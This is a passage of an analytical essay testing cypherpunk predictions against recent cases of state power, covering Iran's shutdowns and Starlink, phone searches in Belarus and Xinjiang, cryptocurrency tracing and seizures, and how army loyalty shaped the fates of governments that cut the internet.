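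The price of a terminal and the threat of prison keep most people from using Starlink. A terminal costs about $2,000 on the black market, and sometimes more. UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026), a summary of an Al Jazeera report, gives the penalty as six months to two years in prison for having a terminal and up to five years for importing or distributing them. In wartime, sending out videos that the authorities consider harmful to national security can bring 25 years, and an espionage charge can bring the death penalty. During the war the authorities arrested dozens of people who they said belonged to a network selling terminals.

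SpaceX is also a chokepoint, outside Iran, because it can switch off any terminal. According to van der Geest, it disabled more than 2,500 in Myanmar in 2025 without a request from the government there. In January 2026 it waived fees for Iranians. Tehran has little of the leverage over SpaceX that Goldsmith and Wu described, but the company's Iranian customers depend on its continuing to help them.

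### The electricity threat

On 30 September 2026, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, Iran's deputy communications minister, said that the spread of Starlink would be the "final nail in the coffin" of the state's control over cyberspace. He warned, "If this continues, in the next crisis we may be forced to cut electricity" (Gulf News, *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran's internet-control playbook*, 2026).

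This admission strongly supports the cypherpunks. A man whose ministry helps run the shutdowns accepts that they work only on equipment the state controls, and that a technology already in Iranian homes could make them useless. But his remedy supports the other side, because he assumes that a state that loses control of the internet gateway can still cut the electricity, as Syria did in some districts.

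Cutting the power nationwide would be a poor way to take terminals offline. Digital Impact Lab points out that it would also stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and the state's own work, while terminals with batteries or generators might stay online. An ordinary car battery can run a dish for several hours. The government began to restore services after ten days without the internet, so it probably could not go long without electricity either. Digital Impact Lab thinks Hakami mainly wanted to discourage people from buying terminals, and found no other official repeating the threat.

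In October another official, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the National Cyberspace Center, gave a very different account. He claimed that in January Iran had become the first country to deliberately disable Starlink terminals. The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests* notes that he did not say how. His claim is overstated. Reuters reported on 13 January that the service still worked in parts of the country, and *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* found that jamming was severe in some areas and slight or absent in others.

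Both officials may be partly right, because Aghamiri was talking about tens of thousands of terminals and Hakami about a future with many more. Jammers cover limited areas, and police can search only so many roofs. Hughes made the same point about coercing a whole population. Hakami also worries about services that connect satellites directly to ordinary mobile phones. A phone needs no rooftop dish, and owning one does not make anyone a suspect. There is no report of Iranians using such a service in January.

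### Shutdowns without end

Access Now counted a record 313 shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 in 2024, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone research examines growing trend of deliberate internet restrictions*. Iran's June 2025 shutdown falls in that year, and the two much larger ones will count toward 2026. The total is a poor measure of scale. Access Now's definition of a shutdown, quoted in TechRadar's *The Sound of the Silenced*, sets no minimum size, so a cut to one town and a cut to 90 million people can each add one to the total.

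Multiplying people by days measures a shutdown's size better than duration alone. The only longer national shutdown Madory knows of is Libya's in 2011, which lasted nearly six months. Iran's wartime shutdown lasted about half as long, but Iran has 15 times as many people as Libya had then, so Iranians lost roughly seven times as many person-days of access.

Rosson and Anthonio (2026) report in *Deliberately forgotten* that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year, as those responsible try to keep whole populations permanently disconnected. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* names Myanmar and Ethiopia among the places affected and notes that damaged equipment can make it hard to tell when people have regained access.

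In October, Iranian government spokesperson Fatemeh Mohajerani acknowledged that state bodies were still deliberately degrading connections, which she described as protection against cyberattacks. The authorities were also considering rules that would give researchers, journalists and entrepreneurs secure foreign access during future restrictions. Everyone else would presumably have to wait for the restrictions to end or buy a satellite internet dish.

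## Whether force can reach people and money behind encryption

Iranian police could seize a satellite terminal because it had to sit under an open sky. The cypherpunks expected people and money behind encryption to be harder to reach, since police cannot use force against somebody they cannot identify. The mathematics has held up, and nobody has shown that any government routinely breaks the encryption in modern messaging apps. Governments have mostly targeted the phone, the phone company and the owner instead.

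### What an unlocked phone gives away

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so the company running the service cannot read it. Anyone holding the recipient's unlocked phone still can. In *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, a report for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, Garfinkel (2021) points out that even flawless end-to-end encryption does not protect a user whose device is insecure or who is tricked or coerced into revealing a password.

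A case from Belarus shows how little skill this can take. In the third quarter of 2025 the Belarusian KGB, the state security service, made a journalist leave their phone in a locker before questioning them. An officer then had the journalist fetch the phone and kept asking them to unlock it. The journalist thinks the officer watched them enter the PIN. *ResidentBat*, a technical report by Besendorf, Schlüter and Paß for Reporters Without Borders, reconstructs what happened next from the phone's own records. A spying app was on the screen within 54 minutes of the KGB taking the phone, and the journalist had the phone back after about three hours.

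The app requested 38 permissions, which the officers could grant by hand, and read text from the screen through a feature meant to help disabled people use a phone. It exploited no flaw in Android. Versions of the spyware listed Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp among their targets. Encryption protected messages on the way to the phone, but the app copied them once they appeared on the screen. Besendorf and colleagues note that such spyware is far cheaper to develop than the kind that breaks in remotely, and they date the operation to March 2021 at the latest. The phone's antivirus software detected one of the two apps the KGB had installed, and the other came to light because the journalist asked experts for help.

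Belarusian police also use violence or threats during house searches to make people unlock their devices, according to *Operational methods and surveillance*, part of a report on Belarus by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). It also describes officers recovering photos of conversations that the owners had erased. Refusing to unlock a phone may not protect its contents. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, warns that widely available forensic tools can copy everything on a phone, sometimes even when it is locked.

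Hughes had conceded that police could coerce individuals, but he thought coercing a whole population would take too much labour. A KGB officer spent three hours on one phone, which fits that view.

### Searching a city's phones

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is a harder case for him. Police in its capital, Urumqi, forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which searched their phones for forbidden files. Human Rights Watch's *Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed a leaked police database and found that, over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, or about nine per phone, in a city of 3.5 million people.

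The app could recognize a file without interpreting its contents. A short calculation turns any file into a string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, and identical copies always give the same string. The app calculated the fingerprints of the files on a phone, compared them with a police list of about 50,000 and reported any match. It found matches on 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860.

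Software therefore did most of the labour Hughes had counted on. The police used force to get the app onto the phones and could then concentrate on 1,400 owners instead of 1.2 million. Changing a single byte of a file changes its fingerprint, so someone who knew how the app worked could have defeated it, but few residents are likely to have known that or which files were on the list.

The searches were also a poor way of finding violent people, though that matters little to a government willing to imprison the innocent. Of the roughly 1,000 different files that matched, 57 per cent were common religious material, such as readings of the Quran, and nearly 9 per cent had violent content. A former detainee told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, which she passed to a friend. He received six years in prison and she received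 three.

Xinjiang is an extreme case, with checkpoints and mass detention to back up the software. Police elsewhere in China checked phones after the protests of late 2022, apparently by hand and one at a time. Hughes's argument about labour still seems to hold where a government has not put huge numbers of police on the streets.

### Fewer places to hide

An encrypted app is safer to use when many other people use it. Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang* (2019) found that in some investigations police checked phones for any of 51 suspicious tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram and VPNs. Suppose 300,000 of a city's million adults use Signal. An officer who finds it on a phone learns almost nothing. If the app stores stop offering it and only 300 people still have it, the police can question all of them within a few weeks.

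Chinese authorities have made app stores remove encryption apps, circumvention tools and a Quran app used by millions worldwide. These removals make the apps harder to get. Zimmermann had counted on encryption becoming common, but the removals make it rare again, so the people who still use it stand out.

Real-name rules make it harder to stay anonymous on encrypted apps. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required phone companies and messaging services to verify their customers' identities. Many encrypted apps, including Signal and Telegram, ask for a phone number at registration, so if the phone company knows who owns the number, a single official request may be enough to identify a user with an invented name. The Xinjiang police system even flagged people as suspicious if a relative had recently obtained a new number. According to EUAA, the authorities in Belarus identify anonymous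 users through phone numbers, IP addresses and the cooperation of telecommunications companies.

In September 2021 a Belarusian KGB officer and an IT worker named Andrei Zeltser died in a shoot-out at Zeltser's flat, and the authorities opened at least 135 criminal cases over online comments about it. *From Streets to Screens* (2025), a report by Dissidentby and Human Constanta, two groups that document repression, quotes former prisoners who said that in many cases police came less than 24 hours after the comment appeared. The report counts more than 3,476 criminal cases over online activity since 2020, and 2,861 convictions.

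Most of those cases provide little evidence about skilled evaders. At least 2,799 people faced prosecution for comments, posts or messages on social media, and many had written in public. Officers tricked others by joining anonymous video chats, steering the conversation to the war in Ukraine and recording what strangers said. They also used detainees' phones to subscribe them to banned channels, which supplied the evidence for a charge.

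The Telegram project Belaruski Hajun, which collected sightings of Russian troops and had around 345,000 subscribers, is a better test. In early February 2025 the security forces got into its chat and obtained some of its users' personal data. By February 2026 at least 183 people had been detained or convicted, according to EUAA's *Criminal and administrative prosecution*, and a single message to the project could be enough. They had trusted the project to protect them, and one breach exposed them all. But nobody has published how many people sent information, and no count includes those the police never found, so the record of arrests makes the state look more successful than it is.

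Exile puts people beyond a state's physical reach, but rarely everything they care about. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Belarus opens criminal cases against more than 60 journalists in exile* (2025) reports that the authorities seized Tanya Korovenkova's property in October 2024 and that the KGB questioned her relatives four months later. Another exile's 74-year-old mother received a summons. States can put pressure on exiles through family at home, much as they used local companies in Goldsmith and Wu's cases.

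### Money with no company behind it

Belarusian authorities can easily trace donations through domestic banks, and one person received a three-year prison sentence for trying to give about $16 to Belarusians fighting for Ukraine. A human rights specialist told EUAA that donors therefore tend to use foreign payment systems or cryptocurrency, which are much harder to trace.

May predicted untraceable money, and Bitcoin was the first serious attempt at it that did not depend on a company. A person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described it in 2008. Thousands of computers hold copies of one ledger, the blockchain, which lists every Bitcoin payment. To pay someone, a user writes an instruction to move coins from one address to another and signs it with a private key, a number that only the owner should have. Computers called miners gather these instructions into blocks and compete to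 solve a puzzle that can only be solved by trial and error. About every ten minutes, one of them solves it, adds its block to the chain and receives new coins. The others check the block and start on the next.

A cheat who wants to erase a payment must redo the puzzles from that point and overtake everyone else. With 30 per cent of the computing power, a cheat who is six blocks behind has a chance of (30/70)⁶, or about 0.6 per cent, of ever catching up. With more than half, the cheat will eventually catch up. As long as nobody controls that much, there is no head office to raid or customer list to seize. In 18 years, nobody has publicly established who the cypherpunk Nakamoto is.

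Most users are far easier to find, because anyone can read the ledger. A dentist might buy two bitcoins from an exchange, a business that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency and, under rules now common in many countries, checks her passport. If she moves half a bitcoin to a new address and spends it on something illegal, the ledger shows its path from the exchange to the seller, and the police need only ask the exchange who she is. If she later pays with coins from two addresses at once, she needs both keys, which suggests that both addresses are hers. Garfinkel concludes that users of most cryptocurrencies are in practice fairly easy to identify. Newer designs can hide the parties and the amount, but he noted that one of the best known, Zcash, was not yet widely used.

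People who want to hide where their bitcoins came from usually use a mixer. If 100 people each put one bitcoin into a pool and each take one out at a new address, an observer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of matching a given deposit to its withdrawal. Mixing works much less well for someone who puts 5,000 bitcoins into a pool that otherwise holds 100. Molly White, who tracks cryptocurrency thefts in her newsletter, says the trail in many of them ends at Tornado Cash or a similar mixer. Tornado Cash runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, so arresting its developers doesn't shut it down, but a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of a money-transmitting conspiracy in August 2025. In January 2026 he was facing up to five years in prison, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin condemns criminalization of code in appeal for Tornado Cash developer* (2026).

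### Two forecasts

In June 2013, Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded Ethereum, argued in Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Is Not Losing Its Soul* that Bitcoin was largely "unregulable on a practical level". He wrote that exchanges might demand identity papers, but users could disappear once inside the system, and only an outright ban would change that. One of the mixers he recommended belonged to Silk Road, an online drug market, and he wished regulators "good luck subpoenaing" its owner, who called himself Dread Pirate Roberts.

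Less than four months later, FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht in a San Francisco public library. Investigators had connected him with an early advertisement for Silk Road through an e-mail address containing his name. The agents distracted him and grabbed his laptop while he was logged in to the site, before he could close the lid and lock it. The laptop also held the keys to about 144,000 bitcoins. The FBI never had to break his encryption, but the arrest took cleverness as well as force, because it depended on a patient investigator and careful timing.

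Buterin conceded that it would remain very difficult to move large sums out of Bitcoin unnoticed, because an exchange, or the seller of a car or a house, would record the sale. He expected small drug buyers to escape, and they often have. A sceptic who posted as stolfilocal (2014) thought governments did not need to stop the network, because a newsstand facing a hefty fine would not accept bitcoin for chewing gum.

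Garfinkel reached a similar view after considering much larger predictions, including money that displaces central banks and online organisations that replace states. He thought a complete ban on cryptocurrency would be very hard to enforce, and noted that 21 per cent of respondents in a 2021 survey in Vietnam said they owned or used it, although it was illegal there. But a government could close the exchanges and forbid large businesses to accept the coins. A determined government could also try to gain most of the mining power and disrupt the ledger, though he estimated that doing this repeatedly would cost billions of dollars. He expected regulation to fall hardest on the uses that libertarians and anarchists wanted most, and thought it was too early to predict that any of these technologies would transform society as earlier ones had.

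### China's ban on mining

For several years China could have tried to wreck Bitcoin by seizing mining machines on its own territory and using them for an attack, without having to buy the computing power. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining took place there in 2019. In May 2021, when the share was 44 per cent, the government announced a crackdown, and over the following weeks provinces ordered mines to close. In September the central bank and other agencies declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. The government drove the machines away rather than seizing them.

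China's share of Bitcoin mining was zero in July 2021, according to the Cambridge figures. The network's total computing power fell by about half, but payments continued because Bitcoin makes its puzzles easier when miners leave. Many machines went to the United States and Kazakhstan, and the network's computing power soon reached a new record.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* put China's share of mining back up at 21.11 per cent by January 2022 and attributed the rise to covert mining. The estimates depend on where miners appear to connect from, which a VPN can disguise, so the earlier figure of zero was probably too low, and some of the miners who seemed to return had probably never left. Hashrate Index, a company that tracks the industry by other methods, gave China 14.1 per cent for the last quarter of 2025 in its *Global Hashrate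 Heatmap Update* (2025), third behind the United States and Russia. *Bitcoin hashrate remains concentrated* (2026) put the figure at 12 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

| Period | China's estimated share of mining | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 75% | Cambridge |
| May 2021 | 44% | Cambridge |
| July 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
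| Spring 2026 | 12% | Hashrate Index |

These miners' electricity use suggests that they survive more by being tolerated than by clever evasion. The late-2025 estimate amounts to about 145 exahashes, or 145 billion billion guesses, a second. A modern machine uses around 20 joules for a trillion guesses, so the total is 2.9 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. Nobody can hide that much demand from a state-owned power grid for years. If the estimate is even roughly right, local officials or power companies with spare electricity are probably letting much of the mining continue. The ban still reduced China's share by more than two-thirds from its level in May 2021. It may have gone no further mainly because the government didn't think the remaining mining was worth more effort.

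### States that shelter hackers

Bitcoin has survived every ban so far. Its computing power fell by 5.8 per cent in early 2026, but ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, attributes this to low profits and old equipment. Governments under sanctions have also found uses for cryptocurrency. Russia legalised mining in 2024 and let companies use cryptocurrency in foreign trade. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Anyone could follow the stolen coins on the public ledger, but foreign police cannot search premises in North Korea.

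Ransomware gangs depend on the same kind of protection. They encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency, for the key. May's claim about strong encryption holds here too, since victims such as hospitals and town councils can't break it. In February 2024 police from Britain, the United States and other countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the most active gangs. Three months later they named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

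Investigators had therefore identified a man who had hidden behind a pseudonym, which the cypherpunks thought encryption would prevent. He was not jailed, because he was believed to be in Russia, whose constitution forbids the extradition of citizens. The Russian state's power to keep American police out protected him more than his own skill did. The government can also withdraw that protection when it suits its interests. In January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of another gang, REvil, and said it had acted at the request of the United States.

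### The $15 billion seizure

In October 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it held 127,271 bitcoins, worth about $15 billion, and was asking a court in Brooklyn for permission to keep them. It was the largest forfeiture case in the department's history. Prosecutors said the coins belonged to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. They accused him of running compounds where captive workers cheated people around the world through fake investments.

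Prosecutors described large sums being split among many addresses on the ledger and later gathered into a few, which makes a trail longer without erasing it. Some of the money had also passed through mining businesses, because newly mined coins have no history. To connect the addresses with a person, prosecutors relied on records that Chen allegedly kept himself, which listed wallets and their seed phrases. A seed phrase is a string of words from which software can regenerate the private keys, so anyone who obtains it can move the coins.

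The announcement did not explain how the government had obtained the keys. In November a Chinese state cybersecurity agency accused the United States of obtaining them by hacking. The coins had left the wallets of a mining business called LuBian in December 2020, and independent researchers had found that its keys came from a faulty random-number generator with only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible starting points. A computer testing a million a second could try them all in 72 minutes. No computer could ever try all the possible values of a properly made key. It is not publicly known who took the coins in 2020, but if the Chinese account is right, the largest seizure on record began with someone noticing a bad key and did not require threatening Chen.

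Chen was still free when the Justice Department charged him, because he was powerful in Cambodia and had advised its prime ministers. In January 2026 the Cambodian authorities arrested him and sent him to China.

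## Whether control of the network keeps a government in power

Clinton expected the internet to weaken autocrats, and officials who cut it off during a crisis evidently agree. The rulers of Egypt, Bangladesh and Nepal fell within three weeks of restricting the network, while those of Belarus and Myanmar restricted it and stayed in power.

| Case | What the government restricted | For how long | What protesters did next | Soldiers and police | Result |
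|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Nearly all internet access, and mobile phones at first | Five days from 28 January | Spread across Cairo and kept growing | Crowds overwhelmed the police, and the army would not fire | Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Mobile data, home connections and social media | Five days with almost no connection in July, about ten without mobile data, and again in early August | Paused, then returned to demand that the government resign | Police shot protesters, but the army finally refused to | Sheikh Hasina fled on 5 August |
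| Nepal, 2025 | 26 social media platforms | Four days from 4 September | Marched on parliament and the next day set fire to it | Police shot protesters, and the army did not fight for the government | K. P. Sharma Oli resigned on 9 September |
| Belarus, 2020 | Most internet access, then mobile data during marches | Two and a half days from 9 August, then hours at a time | Marched every Sunday for months | Nearly all obeyed | Alexander Lukashenko stayed |
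| Myanmar, from 2021 | Facebook, night-time access, then mobile data | Months | Marched, went on strike and later took up arms | Most obeyed, though thousands deserted | The army kept the main cities but lost much territory |

Nepal differs from the others because Oli was an elected prime minister and his ban helped start the protests. He blocked the platforms because they had not registered with the government, at a time when many young people were already angry about corruption. Zhang and Sastry cite an Al Jazeera report that counted 19 deaths in the clashes. The government lifted the ban that night but still fell. Hobbs and Roberts would have expected trouble, because the ban was sudden and people had no good substitute for the blocked platforms.

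In Belarus in 2020, many people got round the state's internet restrictions. Crowds learned where to gather from a Telegram channel run from Poland that had about two million subscribers, in a country of fewer than ten million. The state had failed to stop individuals from evading its controls, and had largely failed to restrict the population as a whole. But police arrested more than 30,000 people by the end of the year, and Lukashenko remained president.

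### Why counting survivors misleads

Rosson and Anthonio list 64 shutdowns during protests and political instability in 19 countries in 2025. The same rulers were still in power at the end of the year in 18 of those countries, while soldiers had taken over in Guinea-Bissau. The survival rate of 95 per cent is inflated by countries such as India and Panama, whose governments were in little danger of being overthrown. Nepal is missing from the list, presumably because its ban came before the protests.

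Comparing these governments with ones that cut nothing can produce the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that shutdowns topple governments, because governments tend to cut the network when they are already in danger. In an invented example, 100 governments face no unrest and leave the network alone, and two of them fall. Another 20 face mass protests, and eight of them would fall without a shutdown. All 20 cut the network, and six fall. That is 30 per cent of the governments that cut the network, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, even though the shutdowns saved two governments.

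A shutdown can also look effective when it has no effect. Suppose a government's survival depends only on whether its army is loyal. Of ten threatened governments with loyal armies, one falls, and of ten with wavering armies, seven fall. A ruler who is about to send in troops has more use for a shutdown, so nine of the governments with loyal armies cut the network, but only three of those with wavering armies do. On average, three of the 12 governments that cut the network will fall (25 per cent), compared with five of the eight that didn't (63 per cent). The governments that cut it fall less than half as often, but only because more of them have loyal armies.

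Governments may also choose when to block. *Modern Communication Technologies, Protests, and Service Blocking* (Ananyev, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) models citizens who share a dislike of their government but need messaging apps to find out how many others will risk a protest. If most people are fairly content, few will march whatever they learn from the apps, so blocking is not worthwhile. If people are furious, they will march even without the apps. Blocking helps the government most between these extremes, when people would march only if they knew that others would.

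Ananyev and colleagues then examined when governments actually blocked such services, and found that they were most likely to do so when expected discontent was at intermediate levels. The pattern appeared in countries with relatively few police, where protesting is less dangerous. If governments mostly block services when blocking is likely to work, its success in those cases is a poor guide to whether it would help a ruler whom nearly everyone already wants to remove.

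### Whether the Egyptian cut spread the protests

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by following a single city before and after a shutdown. Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student at Yale, did this for Cairo in a conference paper that attracted wide attention in 2011. He argued that Mubarak's shutdown had made the unrest worse.

Slee (2011), in a critique of the draft, explains the model behind this claim. A few people will protest whatever others do, and everyone else joins once enough of their contacts have joined. Links to inactive people hold a person back, so removing links can set off a protest. For example, a Cairo shopkeeper will march if at least half of the people she hears from are marching. Her two next-door neighbours are marching, but the eight friends she follows on Facebook are not, so she stays at home. When the government cuts the internet, she hears only from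 the neighbours, and she joins the march. If the eight friends were marching and the neighbours were not, the cut would instead keep her at home.

Hassanpour based his argument on where people protested. For three days the crowds had concentrated around Tahrir Square, in the centre of Cairo. On 28 January, hours after the cut, eight protests broke out in different parts of the city. By six in the evening the police had lost control and the government had called in the army. Hassanpour thought the cut had angered people with no interest in politics, forced people to meet face to face and scattered the protests over too many places for the police to control. As CBS News describes his argument, people had to leave the house to check on relatives and find out what was happening.

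Slee called this one possible reading among many. He found Hassanpour's survey of earlier revolutions unconvincing, and thought the paper confused social media with mass media. Some of the scattering would also have happened even with the phones working. The 28th was a Friday, and before the cut the organisers had called for marches after midday prayers, which people attend at mosques all over the city. Hassanpour's study is good evidence that the cut failed to stop a movement already under way, but much weaker evidence that it enlarged the movement.

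*Unplugging a Nation* (Dunn 2011) describes how the government first attacked particular content, then shut down whole platforms, and then used the networks to send its own messages. It made mobile operators send pro-government texts to their customers, who by then could receive little else.

### Townships with and without a signal

Myanmar offers a better comparison, because the same shutdown affected some places much more than others. In *Technology of liberation or control*, Fertig studied the nationwide block on mobile data that the army imposed six weeks after its February 2021 coup. He used a model of how radio waves travel over hills and valleys to estimate how many people in each township had a usable signal, then combined these estimates with records of protests and violence and more than 17 million Facebook posts. Townships that already had hardly any signal lost little in the shutdown,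 so they show roughly what would have happened elsewhere without it.

The army's shutdown reduced peaceful opposition. Protests fell by about 25 per cent nationally, and daily Facebook posts by more than half. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9 per cent. Armed clashes and attacks on civilians did not change in the same way.

Later shutdowns still reduced Facebook activity but had no significant effect on demonstrations. Fertig thinks this is because opponents had stopped organising on Facebook after the army arrested people for their posts and filled the site with threats and propaganda. Street protests had also shrunk by then, so a shutdown had fewer to prevent. In either case, police work had made the later shutdowns largely unnecessary.

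Fertig's and Hassanpour's results seem to conflict, possibly because they describe protests at different stages. In *Pulling the rug out from under the feet*, Schwarz and Paula examined full shutdowns in Africa between 2016 and 2023. They found that shutdowns had little effect on protests already under way but made protests less likely to start in new towns. People who have marched together for a week know one another and know where to meet, while people in a town without protests may need the internet to find out who else is willing. Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) similarly found, in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, that existing protests in African countries often continued or grew after a shutdown.

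Bangladesh went through both stages within a month. According to *Internet blackouts and digital authoritarianism* (2025), a study based on interviews and similar evidence, the July shutdown stalled coordination and hid repression. The movement recovered when people uploaded their videos late and Bangladeshis abroad collected them. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) finds that in the final phase repression stopped deterring people and provoked more resistance. The shutdown gave Hasina perhaps ten more days, and when it ended, evidence of what her police had done in the meantime came out.

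### Shutdowns as cover for an attack

A government may also cut the network to help its soldiers, without expecting the cut to calm anyone. In *Pulling the plug* (2015), the political scientist Anita Gohdes tested this in Syria by comparing daily records of killings by the government with the dates of nationwide network blackouts between March 2011 and September 2013. The government killed significantly more people just before and during the blackouts than on other days, especially where its troops were fighting armed opponents.

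To check that this was not a coincidence, she repeated the analysis with each blackout moved to a false date up to 30 days earlier or later, and the effect disappeared. Killings also did not rise after the blackouts ended, so the government was probably not reacting to protests that the blackouts had provoked. She told EFF that the blackouts did not directly cause the killing. In her view, the army cut communications when it attacked because rebel groups used the internet to coordinate and locate targets.

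Gohdes also asked whether the government was trying to hide atrocities. If it was, more deaths than usual should have gone unrecorded during blackouts. Researchers can estimate unrecorded deaths by comparing independent lists of victims. If two lists of 100 names have 50 names in common, each list has caught about half of the deaths, and the true total is around 200. A smaller overlap means more unrecorded deaths. Gohdes found no sign that blackouts increased the number of unrecorded deaths in Syria. In a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book, however, she writes that Iran's repression during the November 2019 shutdown was meant to cover up violence by the security forces.

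Keeping people connected can also help a government kill. Gohdes (2014), in *Repression in the digital age*, used software to classify more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian government as targeted or untargeted. A higher share of the killings were targeted where the internet worked than where it did not. She attributes the difference to surveillance, since a government that cuts people off can no longer read what they write. A government therefore loses information as well as money during a shutdown, which may be one reason most shutdowns are short.

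### Mobile internet and trust in government

Ordinary censorship may do more than a shutdown to keep a ruler safe, because it operates for years and can shape what people think of him before any crisis. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) studied the arrival of 3G, the first mobile technology fast enough for ordinary browsing and video. It combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

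The economists compared regions of the same country that received 3G at different times. On average, 39 per cent of a region's people gained access over the decade, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points as a result, from an average of 51 per cent. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would reduce confidence by about 6.4 points. The share of people who thought the government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent.

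Phone companies might have built masts first in places that were already turning against the government, so the economists checked for this. Confidence in the government had not begun to fall before 3G arrived. It did not fall with the older 2G networks, which could carry text messages but little else. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change. The economists also got similar results when they used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of masts but has no obvious connection with politics.

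As 3G spread, approval of the government fell most where the state controlled newspapers and television but left the internet fairly free, as Russia did then. In countries that censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but did not change approval. Zhuravskaya said of these countries, in a lecture quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Mixed Censorship Model Is a Boon for Online Activism* (2020), "3G expands, but government approval doesn't fall."

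People in strict autocracies may hide their opinions from a survey, which would produce the same flat line, although Chen and Yang's students in Beijing were mostly frank. Governments that censor also differ from others in many other ways, and no experiment determined which ones censored. The result still counts against Clinton's prediction, because mobile internet seems to reduce trust in a government only where people can read what they like on it. In China, most people are online, the government filters what they see, and one party has stayed in power.

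Lower trust in government doesn't remove a ruler on its own. In Europe, 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region, because voters could act on what they had learned. Where elections are rigged, unhappy people have to protest in the streets, and what happens then depends on the army and police.

### Whether soldiers obey

In all five countries, whether the government survived broadly matches what the armed forces did. Egypt's army announced on 31 January that it would not use force against the protesters, two days before the internet came back and 11 days before Mubarak resigned. In Bangladesh, the army chief told his generals on the night of 4 August that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, according to officers who later spoke to journalists. Hasina left by helicopter the next day. A few hundred Belarusian officers resigned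 in protest, but the riot police stayed. In Myanmar, the army was itself the government, so only a mutiny or a military defeat could have removed it.

Nepal fits less well. Police were still shooting the day before Oli resigned. The army evacuated ministers but did not fight for them, and it took control of the streets only after Oli had gone.

Other cases suggest that a government's survival depends more on whether its forces keep fighting for it than on whether it controls the network. The Shah of Iran's government fell in February 1979, when the army declared itself neutral and nobody in the country had internet access. In January 2026, Iran's forces kept shooting during a shutdown and the government survived. Bashar al-Assad's army fought for him in Syria for more than 13 years, with and without blackouts. When it stopped fighting in late 2024, his government fell in 11 days.

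This explanation can be overstated. Soldiers often abandon a ruler because they can see he is losing, so their disloyalty may be partly a result of his weakness. An officer deciding whether to refuse an order also wants to know what other officers will do, much as a protester wants to know who else will march, and the size of the crowd helps both of them judge. A commander may agree to disperse 500 students but refuse to fire on half a million people who include his soldiers' relatives. If a network shutdown keeps a young movement small, as Myanmar's appears to have done in some townships, the commander may never have to decide whether to fire on a crowd that large.

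The loyalty of the armed forces therefore explains these outcomes better than control of the network does, though five well-known cases are not enough to prove it. Control of the network probably matters most early on, when it can limit how many people join the protests and how many soldiers see films of the shooting. A shutdown could decide the outcome if the army is wavering, but it is unlikely to change much if the army is firmly loyal or has already decided to step aside.

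### Winning soldiers over

A government's physical power consists largely of people following orders, and sometimes its opponents persuade them to stop. This requires cleverness and little or no force, and it takes physical power away from the ruler, which no encryption tool can do. The cypherpunks hoped instead to make force useless by hiding from it, while Goldsmith and Devereaux treat force as something a state simply has.

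Protesters in Egypt and Sudan approached the army in person, which did not depend on a working internet connection. Egyptian protesters climbed onto tanks to talk to the crews and chanted that the army and the people were one hand. In April 2019 Sudanese protesters camped outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum. Some soldiers defended them against other security forces, and within a week the generals had removed President Omar al-Bashir.

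The internet can help with this kind of persuasion. Defectors from Myanmar's army, for example, ran Facebook groups that urged other soldiers to leave. But it can also make persuasion harder. In August 2020, Belarusian women gave flowers to riot police, and activists later published the names of more than 1,000 officers online. This may have shamed some officers, but others probably concluded that they would be safer if Lukashenko won. Rulers also try to keep soldiers and police loyal, with good pay, flats and separate elite units. Many of Myanmar's soldiers live with their families among other soldiers in closed compounds, where the army can watch them.

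Soldiers who abandon a ruler keep their weapons. *The Power of the Street* (Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun, 2014) describes the struggle between the old ruling party's elites, the Islamists and the military after Mubarak's fall. In July 2013 the army removed Egypt's elected president, and its commander, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, became president the following year.

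## What the record says about a more intelligent adversary

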